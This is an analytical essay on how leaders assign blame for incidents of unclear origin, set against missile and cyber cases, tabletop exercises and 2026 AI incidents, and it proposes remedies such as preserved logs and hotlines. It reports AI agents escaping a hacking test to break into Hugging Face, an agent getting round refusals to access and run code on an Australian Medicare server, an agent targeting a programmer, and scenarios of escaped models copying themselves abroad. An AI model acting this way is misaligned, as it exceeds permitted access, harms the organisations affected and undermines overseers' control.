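On November 15, 2022, a missile killed two men at a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. Russia had fired dozens of missiles at Ukraine that day, so it was the obvious suspect. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members promise to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. The Associated Press, citing an American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, but later withdrew the story.

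Poland's foreign ministry said the missile was Russian-made and summoned the Russian ambassador. This was less of an accusation than it seemed, because Ukraine also used Russian-made missiles. President Andrzej Duda said that night that nobody had conclusive evidence of who had fired it. President Joe Biden said the missile's path made a launch from Russia unlikely. The next day, Duda said it was probably a Ukrainian air defense missile that had gone astray.

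Polish leaders distrusted Russia and most of their voters would have believed the charge, so this is a clear case of restraint. Clearing Russia was also awkward because it meant implicating Ukraine, a friend. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, at first insisted the missile was not Ukrainian. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, eased the problem by saying Russia was ultimately responsible because it had started the war. A government can thus clear a rival of one act and still blame it for the circumstances that led to it.

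Fear of war gave Duda and Biden a strong reason to be careful, and so did the evidence. NATO was watching the area by radar and investigators had the wreckage, so a false charge might have been disproved within a week.

### Checking the conditions

| Condition | American outages | Mumbai | Przewodów |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of escalation | Little sign of it | Strong | Strong |
| No good response | Did not arise, since officials saw no attacker | Yes | Probably |
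| Need for the rival's help | On Ukraine, but not on the outages | Yes, to arrest the planners | No |
| Summit or deal at stake | Yes | Peace talks, which India suspended | Little sign of it |
| Protection of sources | No sign of it | Did not stop publication | No sign of it |
| Likely exposure of error | Yes | No, for the charge against the militants | Yes |
| Convincing explanation that clears the rival | Yes, technical faults | No | Yes, a stray Ukrainian missile |
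| Control of media | No | No | No |
| Result | Officials cleared foreign states | India accused, but did not strike | Leaders cleared Russia of firing the missile |

Leaders cleared a rival in the cases where an error was likely to be exposed and there was a convincing alternative explanation. Neither condition held in the Mumbai case, where India made an accusation. Fear of escalation was strong there too, so it seems to have limited India's actions more than its words. Three cases chosen for contrast cannot show that this pattern holds generally, and the effects of the two conditions are hard to separate because each case had both or neither.

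Protecting sources explains none of these three cases, but Carnegie and Carson's statistics give it the best evidence beyond single cases. The several wars in Carson's book support fear of escalation, though he studied secrecy about military intervention. There is at least one more example of a leader holding back when an error was likely to be exposed. On September 18, 1964, American destroyers again fired at radar contacts in the Gulf of Tonkin, but a search found no debris and Johnson ordered no strikes.

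The evidence on summits is mixed. Trump praised Xi soon after their 2020 trade deal but let his agencies accuse Chinese companies shortly before the 2026 summit. Support for the other conditions comes from individual cases or from reasoning alone. To test them properly, researchers would have to first list crises in which a rival was a believable suspect and then check whether the leader accused it.

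## AI incidents of unclear origin, simulated and real

Few AI incidents have left a government unsure who caused them, so much of the evidence on how officials would react comes from exercises where people play leaders in an invented crisis. In one exercise, players in every session discussed whether China was to blame. But when AI agents got into the systems of two real organizations in mid-2026, neither victim publicly accused a foreign state before learning that the agents belonged to the American company OpenAI.

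### A cyberattack with no known culprit

RAND, an American research organization, ran its Robot Insurgency exercise four times, starting in spring 2025. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*). Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

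Each session lasted two hours and had two turns. In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

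During the first turn, the players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspected culprit | Response the players favored | China's place in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Necessary partner |

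The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilize against China near Taiwan while asking for its help with a rogue AI agent. A president who confronted China in the first week would therefore have been less likely to get the Chinese help needed in the second.

The players also looked for "no-regret" options, meaning steps that made sense whoever was responsible. These steps, which the president could take without naming a culprit, included strengthening the cyber defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that the attack might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

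The players also said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would make them favor more aggressive responses. They feared that China or another state might exploit the crisis even without having caused it, and they wanted ways to deter that. Beijing could easily mistake such a deterrent for preparation to attack, which may be one reason to set up a private channel with China in advance. Players in every session wanted such a channel for discussing rogue AI.

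None of this shows that American officials automatically blame China. Smith and colleagues do not report how many players thought China was guilty. The scenario also encouraged suspicion of foreign states by having the government consider military options against "implicated state actors". But the players knew the exercise was about advanced AI, so they probably thought of a rogue agent sooner than a real cabinet would.

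### Other exercises

In RAND's Viral Uplift exercise, run ten times with 119 participants, a virus designed with AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main questions included whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, and when an act would justify escalation. The capability players wanted most was better biological surveillance and early warning. RAND's summary does not list finding a culprit among the main issues, possibly because the scenario centered on an accident.

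*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes RAND exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's domestic developer, so it could not act against the company without admitting a failure of its own. The officials also had no independent way to judge how dangerous the model was and had to rely on the developer's possibly biased account.

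On July 21, 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, held an exercise called *Red Kraken* in which it told players that the enemy was China. A bipartisan group played the American government during a crisis over Taiwan in 2027, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese government. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets, from ports to the software that schedules cargo. The agent first concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days.

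CSIS found in an exercise that uncertainty about China's intentions could help Beijing even when the attacker was known. While ports recovered, American leaders would have to work out whether China was sending a signal, preparing for war or starting one. But the exercise could not show whether the players would have blamed China for somebody else's attack.

Real leaders often have to act without being sure who is responsible, such as when they are told that a state is 60 percent likely to be the culprit. Neither Red Kraken nor Robot Insurgency tested decisions made with that kind of partial confidence. Red Kraken's players knew the attacker from the start, while Robot Insurgency's players had no known culprit at first and then a confirmed one.

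### What the exercises leave out

Players in these exercises do not have to appear on television, answer an opposition leader or win an election. In two of the four Robot Insurgency sessions, players worried that the public might panic, and disagreed over whether civilians should destroy machines that could be dangerous. But they treated the public as a possible danger or source of help, not as voters deciding whom to blame.

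Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that mobilizing against China brings a benefit of 10 if China is guilty and a loss of 30 if it is not, because the country then loses a partner it needs. If p is the chance that China is guilty, mobilizing is worthwhile when

10p − 30(1 − p) > 0,

which means that p must be above 75 percent. Now suppose that the president gains another 5 in political support from looking tough, whether or not China did it. The condition becomes

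10p − 30(1 − p) + 5 > 0,

and the president will mobilize at anything above about 63 percent. A player with no voters to please has no reason to lower the threshold in this way. The political effect could also be negative, since the president's supporters might fear a war, and then the threshold would rise.

The European exercises came closest to including politics, because the officials had to weigh the downsides of turning against a company their government had promoted. But they did not have to deal with newspapers reporting on that choice.

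### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a test of their hacking abilities escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a New York-based company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers to use. The break-in lasted from July 9 to July 13, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. CSIS describes it as the models' way of completing the test.

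Hugging Face told the public about the attack on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had concluded that an autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole attack, and it had reported the matter to law enforcement, but it named no suspect or country. It did not know which AI model had powered the agents, and suggested it might be a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safety rules or a freely downloadable one without such restrictions.

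Both suggestions assumed that somebody had deliberately attacked the company. In fact, a leading developer had lost control of models during a test. One clue to this was that the software directing the agents looked like a tool for security research.

On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that Hugging Face still had not publicly attributed the attack. The next day, OpenAI identified its own models as the source. Hugging Face had learned this only that week, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

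Identification was quick because OpenAI recognized its own work. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI realized its role only after Hugging Face's announcement. Hugging Face could reconstruct what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, but it did not know who had sent the agents. The search could have taken much longer if OpenAI had not made the connection or had kept quiet.

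Someone could easily have falsely accused China during those five days. Hugging Face had said that the attacker might have used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on such models. A politician who supported the ban could have cited the attack as a reason for it and pointed to Chinese developers of these models.

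Hugging Face used a Chinese model in the investigation. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety rules stopped them from analyzing the attack code. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Two months later, American agencies accused Z.ai and other companies of distillation.

Once the cause was known, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defense, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. By July 28, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report on the attack, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its first statement and promised more within weeks.

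CSIS used an American company's accident to introduce an argument about a Chinese threat, though it did not blame China for the intrusion. It introduced Red Kraken by presenting the intrusion and a speech by Xi Jinping as signs of a new age of cyber strategy, then recommended stronger defenses against Chinese attacks. A leader could make a similar connection without saying anything false.

### The Medicare portal

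In the Australian case, the government seems not to have known about the incident until OpenAI reported it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the events through emails and text messages released in November. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute while working on a request to research medical spending. It then retrieved public and non-public data from a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

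| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents get in | July 9–13 | June 19 |
| Victim notices | By July 16 | September 11, on reading OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI notices | July 18–19, when staff began to see signs | By August 12 |
| Public learns that OpenAI was responsible | July 21 | September 23 |
| Time from entry to public identification | 12 days | 96 days |

OpenAI and the Australian government were both slow to pass on news of the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12 but waited until September 10 to tell Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff found the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Government staff worried that OpenAI might announce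 it before the government was ready.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese blamed OpenAI. He called the situation "unacceptable" and criticized the company for its delay and for using a general mailbox (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). He ordered an urgent review and asked for advice on whether to refer the matter to the federal police. There was no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's personal information.

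### Whether the entry was a hack

Albanese said that the agent had found a way around blocks that repeatedly refused its requests. Two days later, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) questioned whether the agent had needed to get around them. Martin, a journalist, examined archived copies of the website's code and found that it sent anyone using the statistics service to a guest entrance that required no password. The site had added a login page in March 2025 but had also turned on guest access. The "internal file names" that Albanese mentioned may have been visible in the same code, and the files the agent wrote to the server may have been charts that the site produced for every visitor.

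Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was unclear whether the incident was a hack "in the normal sense of the term".

OpenAI's email to Services Australia makes the most innocent explanation harder to accept. OpenAI wrote that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions, and had created a small test file and read it back. That is more than viewing a web page, and OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate its own model's misconduct. The agency's security team also confirmed that the site had a vulnerability.

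Both accounts could be largely right. The government may have left the site open, and the agent may have used that opening in ways the government never meant to allow. Whether this was hacking depends on whether hacking means breaking through a barrier or only acting without permission. Outsiders could settle more of the dispute with the agent's activity logs, but neither OpenAI nor the government had released them when the doubts arose.

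Despite these doubts, OpenAI may be responsible for other incidents. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found that agents it linked to the company used real attack techniques against other websites in May and June, including the Australian health institute's.

They do affect how much of the blame belongs to the government. An account centered on OpenAI's agent suited the Australian government better than one centered on its own badly configured website, although this does not show that officials doubted what they said. Albanese's basic charge stands, since OpenAI agreed that its model had taken unintended actions. Journalists could test the details within two days because a public archive had copies of the site's code, but no similar record exists for most of the distillation accusations.

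### Why nobody publicly named a foreign state

These two incidents do not show that leaders would ignore a rival after a deadly attack. Neither incident killed anyone or cut off an essential service, so nobody faced a frightened public demanding an explanation. Hugging Face is also a company, so its leaders do not face elections. In Australia, OpenAI identified itself before officials had anything to explain.

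By contrast, when American flights stopped in November 2026, officials at first feared that another country was responsible, although they soon told the public otherwise. Suspicion of foreign states may therefore depend on how much damage people can see. But the flights stopped during a war with Iran, after a month of cyberattacks, so the timing may have mattered as much as the damage.

### How people divide blame among AI systems, users and developers

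In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States about a fictional theft in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. Participants rated how much they blamed the AI and the person using it on separate scales from 0 to 100.

| What happened in the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
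| The user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 |

Blame depended most on who had chosen the harmful act, but participants did not judge humans and machines alike. When the roles were reversed and an AI told a person to hack the accounts, participants blamed the person more than the AI.

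Another experiment added the AI's developer, which had either skipped security tests or run them and ignored a warning. Participants judged the developer about equally responsible in both versions. When the AI had chosen to hack on its own, they saw the developer and the AI as causing the theft about equally. Participants held the user less responsible when the developer was included, but their judgments of the AI hardly changed.

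The Medicare case resembles the story in which the AI chooses the method, because the agent had a harmless task and found its own way to the data. OpenAI both developed and deployed the agent, so there was no separate user to share the blame.

Carro and Lagnado told participants exactly what had happened, and their stories included no foreign attacker or political leader. Their results suggest that adding a culprit can reduce the blame on other people involved, which might give a developer a reason to point to foreign hackers. But shifting blame abroad may not work for a leader. In the Kenyan experiment, people who read about the IMF's demands held President Ruto just as responsible as before.

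### Blaming a company instead

OpenAI was an unusually convenient target for Albanese. Because it is an American company, he could place responsibility outside Australia without accusing a foreign government. He did not have to prove that its agent was involved, because OpenAI had already admitted it. If voters asked why his government had not regulated such agents, he could answer that the review would inform the AI legislation the government was already preparing.

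A government would find it harder to blame a domestic company it had funded or praised. The officials in RAND's European exercises faced that problem, and a foreign culprit would have spared them from admitting a mistake. In their scenario, criminals were misusing the model, so blaming foreign criminals could even have been accurate, but it would have left out the developer's weak safeguards.

Governments also need information from the companies they might blame. Shamir and colleagues found that officials depended on what the developer chose to share, and Services Australia learned of the Medicare entry from OpenAI. If reporting an incident leads to public condemnation and a possible police investigation, some companies may report fewer incidents. But Albanese also criticized OpenAI for waiting so long. Punishing delay more heavily than the incident itself would give companies a reason to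 report sooner.

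## How blame incentives would shape the response to an ambiguous AI disaster

Albanese never had to guess who had entered the Medicare portal, because OpenAI told his government. After a deadlier incident, a leader might have to speak before any company comes forward. One forecast is that the leader would blame a foreign rival, and that the quarrel would delay efforts to stop the AI system. It has seven premises:

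1. The cause stays unclear for weeks.
2. Leaders are open to blame because they promoted AI or failed to regulate it.
3. A rival is a believable culprit.
4. Accusing the rival helps the leader at home.
5. The rival answers in kind.
6. The leader then finds it costly to retreat.
7. The two governments therefore start joint containment late, or never.

The forecast depends on all seven steps holding. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones held, all seven would hold only about 21 percent of the time (0.8⁷). The 80 percent figure is invented to illustrate that even when each step is likely, all of them together may not be. Joint containment could also start late for other reasons, such as ordinary secrecy.

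### Testing the premises

How long the cause stays unclear depends largely on who holds the records. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) warns that AI could make some attacks very hard to trace, including sophisticated cyberattacks and slow-acting biological weapons. Attackers could also use AI to spread false stories about who was responsible.

According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), an AI agent that escapes its developer has a lineage, which includes the laboratory that built it and the setting in which it began to act on its own. Investigators have no ideology or associates to trace, but they can trace this lineage early on. The trail fades as the agent acquires computing resources of its own, so investigators have the best chance of finding the source in the first days, when the public also most wants a culprit named.

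In the Hugging Face case, the search ended quickly because OpenAI recognized its own models. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists a smaller incident in which an AI coding agent researched and publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its code. The paper lists both the agent's operator and its underlying model as unidentified. The first premise is plausible, but it holds only if no developer comes forward.

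The second premise is true of many leaders. AsiaOne reports that after the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If an American model later killed people, opponents could quote that remark. The remark also supports the third premise, because a senior official was already describing Chinese models as a danger. China would be a less believable culprit if the failed system belonged to an American company and ran on that company's computers.

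The fourth premise is weaker because leaders gained little from shifting blame in the survey experiments, and nobody has measured whether an accusation helps them more while the cause is unknown.

A rival will almost certainly answer an accusation with words, as Beijing did over COVID-19 and distillation. It is less certain to stop cooperating, since the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents about two weeks after the distillation advisory. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises and found that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. This is weak evidence about human leaders, because earlier research that Payne cites found AI models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

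The sixth premise holds mainly for leaders who claimed certainty or promised a punishment.

The last premise assumes that containment needs the rival's help. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that an incident involving many copies of an AI system would almost certainly cross national borders. Political quarrels have cut off contact between rivals before. According to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, China suspended talks with the United States on military matters, law enforcement and climate change after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in 2022. But Hugging Face contained the July intrusion without help from any foreign government, and no AI incident has yet shown what happens when a government needs its rival's help.

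### When an accusation pays

A simple calculation shows what matters most to a leader deciding whether to accuse. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that engineers investigating the January blackout find that AI agents shut down the grid, but cannot tell who sent them. A leader who cares only about public support accuses the hostile state if

G > r × R,

where G is the gain from accusing, R is the penalty for being proved wrong, and r is the refutation risk. G and R are in percentage points of support. An accusation can be refuted only if it is false, so r is the chance that the hostile state is innocent multiplied by the chance that its innocence would come out in time.

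Say there is a 15 percent chance that the hostile state did it, and a 20 percent chance that its innocence, if it is innocent, would become public before the election. Then

r = 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17.

If G is 3 and R is 10, the expected penalty is 1.7 points. Accusing pays, although the hostile state is probably innocent.

The leader's belief about who did it has little effect. Even a leader who knew that the hostile state was innocent would face an expected penalty of only 2 points, and would still gain from accusing it. The chance of exposure matters far more. If it were 60 percent, r would be 0.51 and the expected penalty 5.1 points, so the leader would lose by accusing. With the other numbers unchanged, accusing stops benefiting the leader when the chance of exposure reaches about 35 percent.

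Suppose also that the hostile state's engineers could help shut down the agents, and that the leader would lose 2 points without their help. At the original refutation risk, a leader who accused the state would lose 3.7 points and gain only 3, so the leader holds back. But much of the harm from slow containment falls on other people or comes after the election. A leader who counted only half of those 2 points would expect to lose 2.7 points in total, and would make the accusation.

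G is the least certain number. If it were 1.5 instead of 3, a leader would not benefit on balance from accusing, even at the original refutation risk. The calculation also leaves out conscience, and many leaders would refuse to accuse a state they thought was probably innocent.

### A domestic model malfunctions

Suppose the grid company's own AI agent, built by a domestic developer with government support, misread a maintenance instruction and shut down the grid.

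The leader is most likely to accuse the hostile state in the first days, before the developer has studied its logs. After that, the developer could refute the charge, but it might prefer not to, because blaming a foreign attack would excuse its product as well as the government. The developer and the government would then both have a reason to keep the logs secret.

If the truth comes out, legislators may act quickly. Two days after OpenAI identified its models as the source of the Hugging Face breach, a Democrat and a Republican in the US House introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the breach as an example. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if ordered to by the Secretary of Homeland Security. The draft is dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach,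 so the sponsors already had a bill, and the breach gave them a better argument for it. The breach would have helped them less if people had blamed it on a foreign rival, and developers could have argued that new restrictions would let that rival catch up.

The hostile state would know that it was innocent and might retaliate against any sanctions. It would probably demand to see the logs before agreeing to talks, and the leader could not show them without conceding that it was innocent. Containment would hardly be affected, because the developer could shut down its own agent. The greater harm is that the flaw might go uncorrected in every other grid that uses the same agent.

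### A rival's model escapes

Suppose a laboratory in the hostile state lost control of a model, which copied itself onto computers abroad and disabled the grid. A leader would be right to say that the state's model did this, but wrong to say that the state had attacked.

The hostile state's government would also have to answer to its own public. It could keep the escape secret, or claim that foreign hackers had stolen the model and released it. Outsiders would struggle to uncover the escape or disprove the claim because the state's laboratory holds the logs. China's control of early records has similarly hampered the search for the origin of COVID-19.

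Talks matter most in this version, because the laboratory's engineers know the model best and may be able to find its copies. Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). But sending a warning also means admitting responsibility, so a government that expects sanctions in return has good reason not to send one. The leader could make a warning more likely by promising to treat an escape as an accident if the other side reports it promptly and shares its records.

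Retaliation could make containment harder. Generous and colleagues warn that a large gap in AI capabilities might lead states to strike each other's AI infrastructure, and that nobody knows how much such a strike would escalate a conflict. Bombing the laboratory might destroy the records needed to stop the model while copies kept running elsewhere. Sanctions might have no effect on the model, because an AI system outside human control might not respond to threats.

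The easiest law to pass at home would be a ban on the hostile state's models, but it would do nothing to prevent a similar escape from a domestic laboratory.

### An unknown group misuses an open model

In the last version, an unknown group downloads an open model, removes its safeguards and uses it to attack the grid. The developer has no logs of the attack because the group runs the model on its own computers. If the developer is based in the hostile state, the leader can truthfully say that the hostile state's technology did the damage, and let people infer that the state was behind the attack.

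An innocent state would find it very hard to clear itself. If it had a 5 percent chance of doing so in time, r would be about 0.04 and the expected penalty about 0.4 points. Adding the full 2 points for lost help brings the total loss to 2.4 points, so the leader would still gain by accusing it. Intelligence agencies might have a lead on the real attackers but keep it secret to protect a source, which would leave the accusation unchallenged.

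Legislators might ban the release of open models, but a ban would not recall the copies people already have. Sanctions would punish a government that may have had no part in the attack and leave the group free to strike again, perhaps in the hostile state itself. This gives both governments a reason to talk. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls for narrow discussions between the United States and China about extreme risks, including forms of misuse that neither government can contain alone. The two governments' interests overlap most in this version of the disaster, but it is also the version in which the evidence poses the least risk to an accuser.

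### Other forecasts

A company could take the blame instead of a foreign state. After OpenAI came forward about the July intrusion, Delangue said Hugging Face strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A company also took most of the blame in the Medicare case, so this outcome is the best-supported forecast for small incidents. The forecast is less convincing for a disaster with many deaths, because the company's lawyers would have more reason to advise silence.

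Shared danger might also bring rivals together. The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss* lists crises between the United States and China since the mid-1990s and finds that both countries tried to de-escalate in most of the recent ones. At their September 2026 summit, they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But de-escalation requires less of governments than joint containment does. After two ships nearly collide, both sides can keep their distance. To stop a runaway AI system, they might have to show each other how their most advanced models work, even though they are competing over that technology.

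The accusation could also be correct and necessary. Generous and colleagues point out that the threat of punishment deters attackers only if they think they might get caught. If investigators find clear proof that the hostile state sent the agents, silence could invite another attack and leave other countries unprepared. A remedy that stopped leaders from accusing anyone would therefore also do harm.

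A damaging accusation against a foreign rival would be most likely when many people have died, no company has come forward and an election is close, and less likely if a developer identifies its own model as the cause within days.

### Remedies and the terms they change

The table applies four proposed remedies to the original calculation, in which the leader gains 3 points and risks 1.7. The size of each remedy's effect is invented, as are the original numbers.

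| Remedy | What it changes | Gain against cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved logs | Raises the chance of exposing a false charge from 20 to 60 percent | 3 against 5.1 |
| Agreed incident criteria | Let a leader seek the rival's help before anyone knows who is guilty, so the leader has 1 point of help to lose | 3 against 2.7 |
| A working hotline as well as the criteria | Makes that help quicker and more useful, so the leader has 2 points to lose | 3 against 3.7 |
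| Steps that need no culprit | Give the leader something else to announce, which halves the gain from accusing | 1.5 against 1.7 |

Preserved logs are the most promising remedy because they discourage false accusations much more than true ones. If there were a 90 percent chance that the hostile state was guilty, r would be only 0.06 even with good logs, and the expected penalty would be 0.6 points.

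The logs would be hard to get from the companies that hold them. Gomez and colleagues argue that AI developers see nearly all the early signs of most incidents but have the least institutional incentive to report them. The AI Kill Switch Act would only partly fix this, because it would require reports only for a short list of events, such as ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage, and only if they occurred outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began in a test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it. An independent body could hold copies of the logs, but it would have to publish its findings before the election to affect the leader's choice. International aviation rules offer one model, because they require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame. A developer might hand over its records more readily on those terms.

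With agreed incident criteria, governments would know when to contact one another. Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs international coordination, an alert or neither. They considered including the intent of whoever was responsible, but left it out because investigators can rarely determine it early and governments can decide whether to coordinate without it. International health rules similarly require countries to report certain outbreaks, whether natural or deliberate.

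These criteria still depend on whether AI was a cause. In a test on ten incidents, they excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. A blackout might not qualify either until engineers had found the agents.

Hotlines have a mixed record. Washington and Moscow used theirs dozens of times during the Cold War, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. The American experience with China has been worse. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that American calls went unanswered after the Belgrade bombing in 1999 and the Hainan collision in 2001. A later military line requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, according to the same paper, and an escaped AI system could spread a long way in that time.

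It is unclear whether the new channel for AI incidents will work better. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. They also use different names for the technology. The American announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, refers to "SI incidents", short for Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese one refers to AI. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings to agree on definitions and notification procedures, share information and review past incidents. If officials had already agreed on definitions and procedures, they could use a call to exchange evidence instead of just denials.

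Leaders can take some steps without identifying a culprit. Players in RAND's exercise favored "no-regret" measures, such as isolating compromised data centers. Generous and colleagues also suggest preparing dedicated teams and placing resources in advance, in case a malicious AI system escapes human control. These steps are worth taking for their own sake, and they could weaken a leader's incentive to blame a rival by letting the leader look active without accusing anyone. But they could also strengthen that incentive, because a country that can contain the agents alone needs its rival's help less, so its leader loses less by accusing the rival.

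Legislators could raise R, the penalty for being wrong, which none of the four remedies does directly. They could require the government to publish investigators' level of confidence whenever it accuses a foreign state. A leader who said there was "no doubt" when investigators had put the chance at 15 percent would have to explain the difference immediately, even if nobody ever found out who sent the agents.
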